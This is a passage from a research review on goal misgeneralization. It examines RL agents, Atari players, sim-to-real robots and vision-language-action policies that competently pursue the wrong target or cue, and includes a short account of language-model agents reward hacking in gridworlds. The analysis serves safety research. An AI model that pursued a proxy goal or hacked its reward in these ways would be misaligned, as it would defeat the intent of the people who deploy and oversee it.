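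Two experiments supported this reading. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on the test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network.

To study the problem in general, Song and colleagues split what the agent observes into two parts:

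φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here, s is the true state of the game and θ is the level. The function f gives the part of the image that means the same in every level, such as the character and its enemies. The function g_θ gives the part that changes between levels, such as the background, and h combines them into one image. The state, reward and rules are the same in every level. An agent overfits observationally if it relies on g_θ.

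A version with a single number shows how this can happen. Suppose s is a cart's distance to the right of a target, so the best move is −s. The agent observes two numbers. One is always s, while the other is s in the training level and −s in a new level. Consider the policy

move = −(α × steady number + (1 − α) × changing number)

In the training level, this gives −s for every value of α, so reward cannot show whether the agent relies on the right number. In the new level, it gives −(2α − 1)s. The cart still returns to the target when α = 1, but does not move when α = 0.5. When α = 0, a cart 3 metres to the right of the target travels another 3 metres to the right.

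Song and colleagues proved a related result. In a simple one-step control problem, ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the reliance on the changing part, so some overfitting is inevitable. In experiments on the full problem, adding irrelevant dimensions to the observation widened the generalization gap, and adding layers to the network narrowed it.

As the cart also shows, the same fault can make an agent freeze or move steadily the wrong way, depending on how much it relies on the changing number. The concept leaves out this difference, and Song and colleagues did not separate the two outcomes.

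Their *Sonic* agent had the right target. It was supposed to move right and still did so on new levels, but it used the wrong cue to decide how to get there and earned only about a fifth of its training reward. Their definition also excludes the moved coin, because it covers only changes to the image, and moving the coin changes the state of the game. The closer parallel is the CoinRun test with altered contrast, which Langosco and colleagues presented as a capability failure.

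Later descriptions of the idea are looser. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) refers to "some misleading signal that is correlated with progress" but that does not carry over to new levels. Out of context, this description would fit "go right" in CoinRun fairly well.

### Causal confusion

Causal confusion arises in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described how such a network can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

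Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images that include the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both predict the recorded driving well. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the light is already on. It has learned to associate braking with the light rather than with reasons to brake, such as a pedestrian in the road.

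The problem doesn't show up until the network drives by itself. Suppose the driver in a recording presses or releases the brake 20 times in 1,000 time steps. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right about 98% of the time. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so if the car sets off without braking, the policy will never brake.

de Haan and colleagues expressed this in the language of causal inference. Only some parts of the observation at time t influence the expert's action. Other parts, like the light, go with the action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. A reliable policy has to predict what the expert would do if somebody set part of the observation by hand, which they write as

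p(A_t | do(X_t))

where A_t is the action and X_t the observation. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake, which shows that the light is not a cause.

The experiments used two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some networks were also given the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the picture. These networks needed far more recordings to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when it played.

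Wang and co-authors' driving results, which de Haan and colleagues reproduced, show the same pattern in a near-photorealistic video game. The two policies they compared differed only in whether they received the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
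| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

These are failures of competence. The policy that received the car's path predicted the recordings better, but it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The dashboard car is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization, because a car that steers well and ignores pedestrians might look as if its only goal were to reach its destination. But that car is a thought experiment, and because it follows a simple rule, "brake when the light is on", it is more like a device than an agent in the sense of Orseau and colleagues.

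De Haan and colleagues also called the failure "causal misidentification", and other researchers have since named particular forms of it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the copycat problem, in which a policy repeats the previous action. In the inertia problem, a driving policy that knows the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so the car may never set off, and the policy is then hardly pursuing a goal at all.

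The term "causal confusion" has a history similar to the dispute over goal misgeneralization. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) remarks that many earlier works had met causal confusion, "though not always under this name", and that one of them blamed covariate shift instead, a change in the inputs a model receives. In all of these works, the policy predicts recorded actions well but performs poorly once it controls the system, which is how Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) define causal confusion in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. That definition, too, applies whether or not the policy fails competently.

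### Using the wrong cue or pursuing the wrong target

In both observational overfitting and causal confusion, an agent bases its actions on the wrong information. It may still have the right target. The robot zookeeper that misreads its map, for example, is still looking for the otters, whereas an agent with the wrong target would walk past them because it is looking for something else.

One way to test whether an agent wants the wrong target, or wants the right one but relied on a poor cue, is to put the real target in plain view. An agent that wants the real target should change course when it sees the target. The CoinRun agent usually did not. This test is not conclusive, because a network that never needed to recognize the target may be unable to respond to it, whatever goal researchers attribute to it. But the test does require researchers to separate the cue from the target and observe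 what the agent does, which neither Song and colleagues nor de Haan and colleagues set out to do.

### Agents that returned to an old goal

The most convincing earlier case would be an agent that went to where a goal used to be. Researchers who model animal navigation sometimes move a reward after training, so their work may contain such a case.

*One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas* (2021) contains the clearest example. After the goal moves, an ordinary actor-critic agent "perseverates at previously rewarded locations", while agents with an added memory system increasingly go to the new location. Perseveration is psychology's term for repeating a response that no longer works. The agent can evidently still navigate, and its wrong target is easy to identify. Unlike the moved-coin test, this experiment examines how quickly agents adapt to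 the change.

It also came too late, appearing in June 2021, a month after Koch and colleagues posted their experiments. *A Computational Theory of Learning Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior with Place Cells* (2022) describes a similar test with simulated rats. Rats controlled by DQN could not reach the goal after it moved, but the paper reports their success rate, not where they went instead.

The claim to the first demonstration therefore holds only in a narrow form. None of the works from before May 2021 reports a reinforcement learning agent that kept its skills in a changed environment and used them to pursue an identified wrong target. Several groups had experimental setups that could have revealed one. Dhiman and colleagues had agents trained on a fixed goal, and Kansky and colleagues had a game that separated good bricks from bad. The claim does not extend to machine learning as a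 whole, because the classifier that relied on snow to recognize wolves dates from 2016. It could still be wrong for reinforcement learning too, since moving a reward is a simple experiment and a single earlier paper describing an agent that went skilfully to the reward's old location would refute it.

### Later cases from outside the safety literature

Since 2021, when the new vocabulary became available, researchers who study Atari games have found related failures. The best-known example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so that paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's.

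Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide. When the researchers made that paddle invisible but left it working, an agent that had played well could no longer catch the ball. Importance maps, which show the parts of the picture that affect an agent's choices, had not revealed this reliance because they highlighted the ball as well as the paddles. *HackAtari* (2024) confirmed the finding and described it as "misaligned behavior".

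Delfosse and colleagues cite both Koch and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues, but use the term "goal misalignment". They define it as optimizing a "side-goal" that agrees with the intended goal in training but not in the test. This is close to the definition of goal misgeneralization, but does not require the agent to stay competent. They also call the behaviour shortcut learning.

It is unclear whether the Pong agent has the wrong target. It may be trying to stay level with the opponent, which would be a wrong target, or it may be trying to hit the ball and using the opponent's position to locate it, which would be the right target with the wrong cue. Delfosse and colleagues' term suggests a wrong target. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe the same agents as using the opponent's paddle to estimate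 the ball's height, which suggests a wrong cue.

Neither altered version of the game shows whether the agent's goal was to stay level with the opponent or whether it used the opponent's height as an estimate of the ball's. When the opponent is invisible, the agent has nothing to follow in either case. When the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent, the agent would stop at the opponent's height in either case.

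Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to many games. They could not obtain the games' source code, so they changed values in the emulated console's memory while a game was running. Their main idea was to make the games simpler, so that added difficulty could not explain a drop in an agent's performance. In Freeway, for example, they stopped all the cars, which made crossing the road trivial.

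The researchers tested agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall. Agents that plan with descriptions of objects and their relations had the smallest drop, about 20%. The researchers also had 128 people each learn one of 15 games and then play its original and altered versions. They report that people, unlike the agents, adapted easily to simpler versions.

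Blüml and colleagues say the agents learned "misaligned policies", meaning policies that rely on shortcuts. They cite Koch and colleagues as evidence that agents use shortcuts instead of learning reliable strategies. The experiments by Blüml and colleagues are strong evidence that the agents had not learned the games as people do, but the scores alone do not show whether the cause was goal misgeneralization or capability failure.

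Two works from 2026 describe agents that head for an identifiable wrong place, for different reasons. One, *EvoNav-Bench*, tests agents that search for objects in indoor scenes and keep a record of what they have seen. In two of three illustrated runs where the target object moves between stages of the test, the agent goes to the object's old position. In the third, it explores further and finds the object. *EvoNav-Bench* attributes the error to an outdated entry in the agent's record. The agent is still looking for the right object, so the error is an outdated belief, not a wrong goal.

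*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models on the tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. After training, the models handle the distributional shift task, which Rainbow and A2C had failed. In another task, the agent has to cross an island without falling into the water, but most of the models learn to walk into it. The study suggests that they mistake water for the goal because both end the episode. The agent also loses a point with each step, so ending the episode quickly in the water scores higher than wandering around. The models clearly pursue a wrong target, but this isn't goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent that learned to do well in training, and these models never did.

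The table applies the three questions to every case, in order of date.

| Work | Stayed competent? | One identifiable wrong target? | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansky and colleagues, 2017 | Mostly not | No | Failure to generalize or learn causes |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 | No | No | Distributional shift |
| Dhiman and colleagues, 2018 | Partly | No | Failure to exploit map information |
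| Witty and colleagues, 2018 | No | No | Poor generalization, brittleness |
| de Haan and colleagues, 2019 | Mostly not | No | Causal confusion, causal misidentification |
| Song and colleagues, 2019 | Partly | No, a wrong cue | Observational overfitting |
| *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas*, June 2021 | Apparently | Yes, the old location | Perseveration |
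| *A Computational Theory of Learning Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior with Place Cells*, 2022 | Unclear | Not reported | Inability to reach the new goal |
| Delfosse and colleagues, 2024 | No | Arguably, the opponent's height | Goal misalignment, shortcut learning |
| Blüml and colleagues, 2025 | Scores fell | Not tested separately | Misaligned policies, shortcuts |
| *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026 | Never did well in training | Yes, the water | Misidentified goal states |
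| *EvoNav-Bench*, 2026 | Yes | No, the right object in its old place | Outdated object entries |

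## Domain randomization and transfer from simulation to robots

Robotics is another field where agents might have skilfully pursued the wrong goal before 2021. Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm, and then run it on a physical robot. Every transfer is an out-of-distribution test, because no simulator matches the real world exactly. Researchers may run only ten trials of a policy and can watch each one, so odd behaviour is also hard to miss.

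Kirk and colleagues point out that the dynamics, the rules for how actions change the state, always differ between simulator and reality. They treat changes in the reward function as a separate problem and ask for more benchmarks that test it. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly separates "dynamics generalisation" from "task generalisation". A robot that has to push a puck to a marker has the same task in the simulator and in the laboratory, just as the reward function stayed the same when Koch and colleagues moved the coin. Transfer to a robot could therefore have exposed the same failure if something that coincided with the target in simulation no longer did so in reality.

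### How domain randomization works

Domain randomization is a common way to prepare a policy for the differences between simulator and reality. It has four steps:

1. Engineers choose which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as friction, the weight of an object or the colour of the table.
2. They choose a range for each parameter.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new value for each parameter from its range.
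4. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the environments that result.

The quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E_μ∼ρ [ R(π, μ) ]

where μ is the list of parameter values for one episode, ρ is the distribution they come from, and R(π, μ) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with those values. In the terms of a contextual Markov decision process, μ is the context. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world may look to the policy like one more draw from ρ.

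*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account of domain randomization for image recognition. It treats each image as the product of two independent variables, one relevant to the decision (such as an object's position) and one irrelevant (such as its texture). Training across many values of the irrelevant variable encourages the network to ignore it.

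This works only for the features that engineers vary. Suppose the marker is in the same place in every simulated episode. Then, whatever ranges they choose for friction, weight and lighting,

J("push to the marker") = J("push to the usual spot")

Robot studies that used domain randomization could have revealed a policy that had learned to reach the target's usual location, rather than the target itself, only if their designers also moved the target. Otherwise, they would have the same limitation as the original CoinRun, in which the coin is always at the end of the level.

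### What three studies varied

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. The network was a supervised detector, not a reinforcement learning policy, and ordinary motion-planning software moved the robot arm. For each training image, they randomized the positions and textures of the objects, the textures of the surroundings, the lights, and the camera's position and angle, and added up to ten distractor objects. The textures were deliberately unrealistic, for example a chequered pattern in two random colours.

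The table's height and the target object's size and shape stayed fixed in the simulation. The object's colour was random, so the detector could recognize it only by size and shape. On 480 real photographs of eight kinds of object, the average error in locating the object was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

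Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used domain randomization to train a reinforcement learning policy. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The reward was 0 when the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default), the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5), the height of the table (from 73 to 77 cm) and the delay between actions. The arm's design and the reward function stayed the same.

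Each training episode had a new random target and new dynamics, and the policy received the target's position as an input. The best policy had memory, so it could infer the dynamics from how the arm and the puck had responded so far.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
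| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Success depended heavily on particular parameters. When Peng and colleagues kept the delay between actions fixed in training, the policy with memory succeeded in only 29% of its robot trials. When they trained it without simulated sensor noise, it succeeded in 25%.

In both studies, engineers set the ranges by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated this step for a five-fingered hand at OpenAI. Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. Suppose the simulated cube's width now varies between 5.5 and 5.9 cm. The algorithm sets the width to 5.9 cm, draws the other parameters at random, and records how many goals the policy achieves. If the average over enough trials is above an upper threshold,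 the algorithm raises the 5.9 cm limit by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the algorithm lowers the limit. The algorithm selects environments by how well the policy performs in them, whereas regret-based training selects them by how much reward the policy misses.

By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the true value is about 9.8). The rewards kept the same form throughout. The policy earned a reward for getting closer to the goal and 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube. Existing software computed the solution to the puzzle, and the policy only had to carry out each move.

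The researchers ran each policy ten times on the real hand, using a scramble of 43 moves. A policy trained with manually set ranges completed an average of 1.8 moves, while the best policy trained with automatically widened ranges completed 26.8. The latter completed at least half the scramble in six trials and the whole scramble in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the same policy never completed the scramble.

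### Moving the target as a matter of course

All three studies varied the target's position or orientation. Tobin and colleagues placed objects at random, Peng and colleagues drew a new target for every episode, and Akkaya and colleagues generated a new random goal whenever the hand reached the previous one. The researchers wanted a robot that could reach any target it was given, and none of them presented the variation as a precaution against the robot learning a proxy for the goal.

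A policy that had learned to push the puck to a fixed location would still have done badly in Peng and colleagues' robot trials. The target could be anywhere in a 30 cm square, and the puck had to end up within 7 cm of it. If the targets were spread evenly, a policy that always pushed the puck to the centre of the square would succeed in π × 7² / 30², or about 17%, of the trials, compared with 89% for the real policy. A policy that ignored the target would get similarly poor returns in training, so training would have strongly discouraged it. The target's position changed with every episode, whereas in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had been enough to make a large difference.

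Peng and colleagues' training method further weakened the link between targets and places. When it replayed a recorded episode, there was an 80% chance that it would treat the target as having been somewhere else, such as where the puck ended up. The policy therefore also learned from failed episodes what to do for targets other than the original ones.

The policies for the puck and the cube also received their goals as numbers. Unlike the CoinRun agent, they did not have to pick out a target from an image, so they had less opportunity to learn the wrong visual feature. This design removed the most obvious cause of goal misgeneralization, so the studies are weak evidence that robots trained by reinforcement learning are immune to it. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI co-authored all three studies, so they represent one line of research and can't establish what was routine across robotics.

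### How the robots failed

Akkaya and colleagues describe only failures of control. The hand dropped the cube, got stuck while turning a face, or let the whole cube slip round when only one face should have turned. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or took more than 128 seconds on a move.

Sometimes the hand accidentally turned the wrong face. The best policies usually turned it back and then made the intended move, although nobody had changed the goal. This is nearly the opposite of goal misgeneralization, since the hand executed a move badly but kept pursuing the right target. An observer who saw only the wrong turn might suspect that the target was wrong.

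Peng and colleagues likewise describe a policy that corrected itself when the puck overshot. They do not report where the puck went in the ten trials that failed without randomization. Poor control most likely caused those failures, because the policy trained without randomization also did badly in simulation when the dynamics varied.

Tobin and colleagues' study contains a more ambiguous case. They trained some detectors only on images without distractor objects, where the target was alone on the table. On real photographs of the target alone, these detectors had an average error of 1.5 cm, almost as good as the full method's 1.3 cm. With distractors present, their error rose to 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. The detectors may have learned to find whatever was on the table, which was equivalent to finding the target in every training image. If so, they sometimes located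 the wrong object quite accurately. But Tobin and colleagues report only distances, and estimates that matched no object could produce the same average. Even if the first explanation is right, this would be a shortcut in a supervised detector, not an earlier case of goal misgeneralization in a reinforcement learning agent.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many robot policies now take written instructions. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a sentence such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and produces arm movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Causal confusion arises in this kind of training too. Although there is no reward function, the instruction clearly names the intended target.

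LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most widely used benchmark for these models. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticized it for testing policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with only tiny changes in where the objects start. Policies score above 90% on LIBERO, but as with ordinary CoinRun levels, the score does not show which goal they have learned.

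Zhou and colleagues tested three policies in altered scenes: the open model OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they moved an object, the arm tended to reach for its old position. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 tolerated roughly twice that distance.

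A robot that reaches for an object's old position and closes its gripper on nothing resembles the agent that ran to the corner where the cheese used to be. But the robot may just be replaying a recorded movement. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, it would then be better described as a device than as an agent.

### Changes that leave the right action alone

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested policies under seven kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting, instruction wording and object layout. OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of the altered tasks overall, and OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved training, succeeded in 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a best result of 87.8% but describes large rearrangements of the scene as unresolved.

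Most of these changes do not alter what the robot should do, so a robot that ignores its instruction and carries out a familiar task can still score well. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robots ordinary LIBERO tasks without any instruction. LIBERO divides its tasks into four suites. The table compares their results for OpenVLA-OFT with the model's scores when instructions were reworded.

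| Suite | No instruction (Fang and colleagues) | Reworded instruction (*LIBERO-Plus*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.2% | 80.5% |
| Object | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Goal | 10.0% | 53.2% |
| Long | 85.0% | 87.0% |

The two studies ran separately, so small differences between their results mean little. But in three suites, the robot did about as well with no instruction as with a reworded one. The exception is the Goal suite, where all the tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. A high score for coping with new wording may therefore show only that the robot could do the tasks without the instruction.

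Other benchmarks can hide the same problem. *LangForce* (2026) trained one policy with instructions and another without them. On 24 household tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) warns that high success rates may not separate skill at handling objects from the ability to choose the object the instruction names. This distinction is close to the one between capability and goal, though the paper uses different terms.

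### Carrying out the old task

Fang and colleagues separated the two by keeping LIBERO's layouts but giving the robot new instructions that it could physically carry out. They then counted how often it completed the requested task and how often it completed the training task.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the training task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
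| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Counting robots that complete the wrong task is much like counting CoinRun agents that reach the end without the coin. The robots' failures are clearly competent, because each robot has found an object, grasped it and put it in the right place for the wrong task.

Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the robot be capable of doing what it was asked. Fang and colleagues have some evidence of this capability. When they removed the object of the training task from a set of scenes, average success at the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could evidently do more of these tasks than they had attempted, but the familiar object had distracted them.

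In tests on a real arm, they also added a few demonstrations of the neglected tasks, which resembles the "small amount of tuning" in Shah and colleagues' definition. With two demonstrations of each task, π0.5 went from three successes in ten to eight at putting a cup on a plate, and from none to eight at putting it in a basket. But when it had to choose one cup from three identical ones, it succeeded only four times in ten for the left cup and twice in ten for the right. The definition therefore fits the plate and basket failures better than the failures to choose the correct cup.

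*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar failure in policies trained on a much larger collection of robot data. Three policies told to put a spoon on a towel all consistently performed "pick up the coke" instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories' datasets.

Their explanation is that each dataset covers few scenes and few tasks, so a camera angle or a background can reveal which task to perform. They measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the object's position, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera angle. For two datasets of equal weight that share no values of either factor, and in which u and v are independent within each dataset, the link is

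Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the total variety within the datasets, measured in bits, and Ī runs from 0 (no link between the factors) to 1 (each factor determines the other). If each dataset has one position and one camera angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has two equally common positions and two equally common angles, C rises to 4 and Ī falls to 0.5.

Xing and colleagues tested shortcut learning on a real robot arm. They trained π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, then asked it to do one task while filmed from the other task's angle. Human judges rated its reliance on the shortcut, choosing the task by camera angle, at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, reliance on the shortcut fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. In their simulated experiments, policies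 stopped following the shortcut before they learned to do the right task, which suggests that pursuing the wrong goal and lacking the skill to achieve the right one were partly separate problems.

### More than replaying a movement

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on whether these robots merely replay movements. The paper also corrects how Zhou and colleagues' benchmark passes instructions to a policy, so the original scores for changed instructions call for some caution. After this correction, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, a model from Nvidia, still did far worse when the changed instruction required a different action than when it did not.

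The researchers then examined 381 attempts by π0.5 at deliberately altered tasks and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of attempts it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task and sometimes another task from training. In 27% it followed the new requirement at least approximately, and in only 4% did its movements have no coherent direction. If the same holds for other policies, most failures on such tests are cases where the robot competently carries out a behaviour it learned in training instead of the new task.

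When Chen and colleagues swapped two objects, the robot often went to whichever object now stood in the target's usual place. When they moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. In all nine trials that combined the two changes, the robot tracked the wrong object to its new position. A recorded movement could not do that, so "go to whatever is in the usual place" describes these trials better. Randomizing the target's position would have penalized this kind of location proxy.

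Researchers disagree about what triggers the familiar behaviour. Fang and colleagues think the scene overrides the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that changing the instruction can make the robot switch to a different training task, so the instruction affects the behaviour but selects the wrong task. Both could be right, since the scene identifies the task in some suites and the instruction does in others. According to *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the cause is training on actions alone, which encourages "almost unconditional grasping behavior" and weakens the model's understanding of language.

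These researchers mostly explain the failures by what the policy relies on rather than by its goals. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to memorization, Xing and colleagues to shortcut learning, and Fang and colleagues describe "counterfactual failures" caused by "vision shortcuts". Chen and colleagues use the term "instruction-action binding" and trace it to underspecification. Yet Fang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found it necessary to record whether a failed robot was competently doing something else. That supports the case for distinguishing such failures from incompetence, whatever term is used.

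These studies all date from 2025 or later, so they don't support the case for prior art. They also concern policies trained by imitation, so Langosco and colleagues' definition would apply only if someone wrote a reward function for the requested task. Shah and colleagues' definition applies more directly.

Chen and colleagues' attempts to correct the problem show that it depends closely on what varies in training. They trained one policy for a real arm on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts that needed different movements for the same instruction. With objects in new positions, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. In simulation, they trained on altered scenes that varied where a bowl had to go. When they named a new destination, the robot wrongly used the old one in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But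 every instruction in that part of the training data referred to a bowl, and the robot still picked up the bowl when they named a different object.

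## Whether the agents have goals or only feature preferences

Chen and colleagues' robot followed the wrong object to a new position. An observer could say that the robot had the wrong goal, or only that its movements depended on whatever stood in the usual place. Both kinds of description also fit the maze agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then went to a yellow gem instead of a red line. Langosco and colleagues described its objective as navigating to the yellow object. A more cautious description is that part of its network responds to a colour and this response steers the agent.

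If goals and feature preferences predict the same behaviour, "goal misgeneralization" is little more than another name for shortcut learning. But a goal normally implies more than a response to a feature. An agent with a goal should reach the same target by different routes, even when a route first leads away from it, and its choices between targets should be consistent with one another. Several studies since 2022 have tested maze agents in enough detail to show how far they meet these conditions.

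### The yellow gem again

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes to find out why the original agent chose the gem. They first found a weakness in the original test. The program shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves only a few coloured pixels for each object in a large maze. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many of the original trials the agent may have gone to the only object it could see.

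They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, in which both objects stayed visible. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random agent took 96, so a loss of competence would have been easy to notice.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. An agent that makes both choices does not consistently prefer colour to shape, because neither the red line nor the green one matches the yellow of the training target.

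The way the agent receives colour explains this behaviour. Each picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the green grid. A red line does not show up there, so the agent goes to the yellow gem instead. A green line and the gem both show up, so the agent goes to the line, which has the familiar shape. An agent that relies on the red grid would do the reverse. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice between the red and green grids arbitrary, since either works equally well in training.

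To check this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. If the channel explained everything, an agent's choice of line should predict whether it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The choice accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents in that preference.

Another result does not fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line looks exactly like the training target in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it. About half chose the gem instead, and the researchers write that they cannot explain why.

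Some agents behaved differently from nearly all the others, although only their random seeds differed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single channel.

The results favour the more cautious description, that the agents have only feature preferences, because "the yellow object" poorly describes what many of them responded to. The failure is still not an ordinary loss of skill, since most of the agents went efficiently to one of the objects, although a four-step path in a maze without dead ends requires little navigation.

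### One network with two destinations

The agents that learned to find cheese in the top right part of a maze had to navigate much larger mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five-square region in the top right corner.

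The researchers collected 5,239 test mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went towards the corner, and in a few it went to neither. "Go to the corner" is therefore a poor description of this network, even though it sometimes ignores the cheese.

The network's choice was partly predictable. A statistical model that used three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length. This is odd for an agent that wants cheese and weighs how far it must walk, since it cannot cross the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it. They describe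 the network as having several goals that depend on context, but their finding could equally describe a network that responds more strongly to a feature at close range.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, similarly found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals in a simple environment where researchers could specify only some goals explicitly. The agents' choice of goal was "often inexplicable". The proposed explanation is that subtle features of the environment act like unintended instructions about which goal to pursue.

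If that is right, an agent can have both a goal and a feature preference. One feature can select the destination while the rest of the network computes how to get there. But the proposal is hard to refute unless researchers can identify in advance which features select the destination, because any unexplained choice can be attributed to a feature that nobody has found yet.

### Changing the target inside the network

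Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network handles the destination separately from the route, so Mini and colleagues examined the network's internal signals. A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They inspected these channels and found 11 whose strongest values tracked the cheese's location in the maze.

They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. This suggests the channels affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but also carried some other information.

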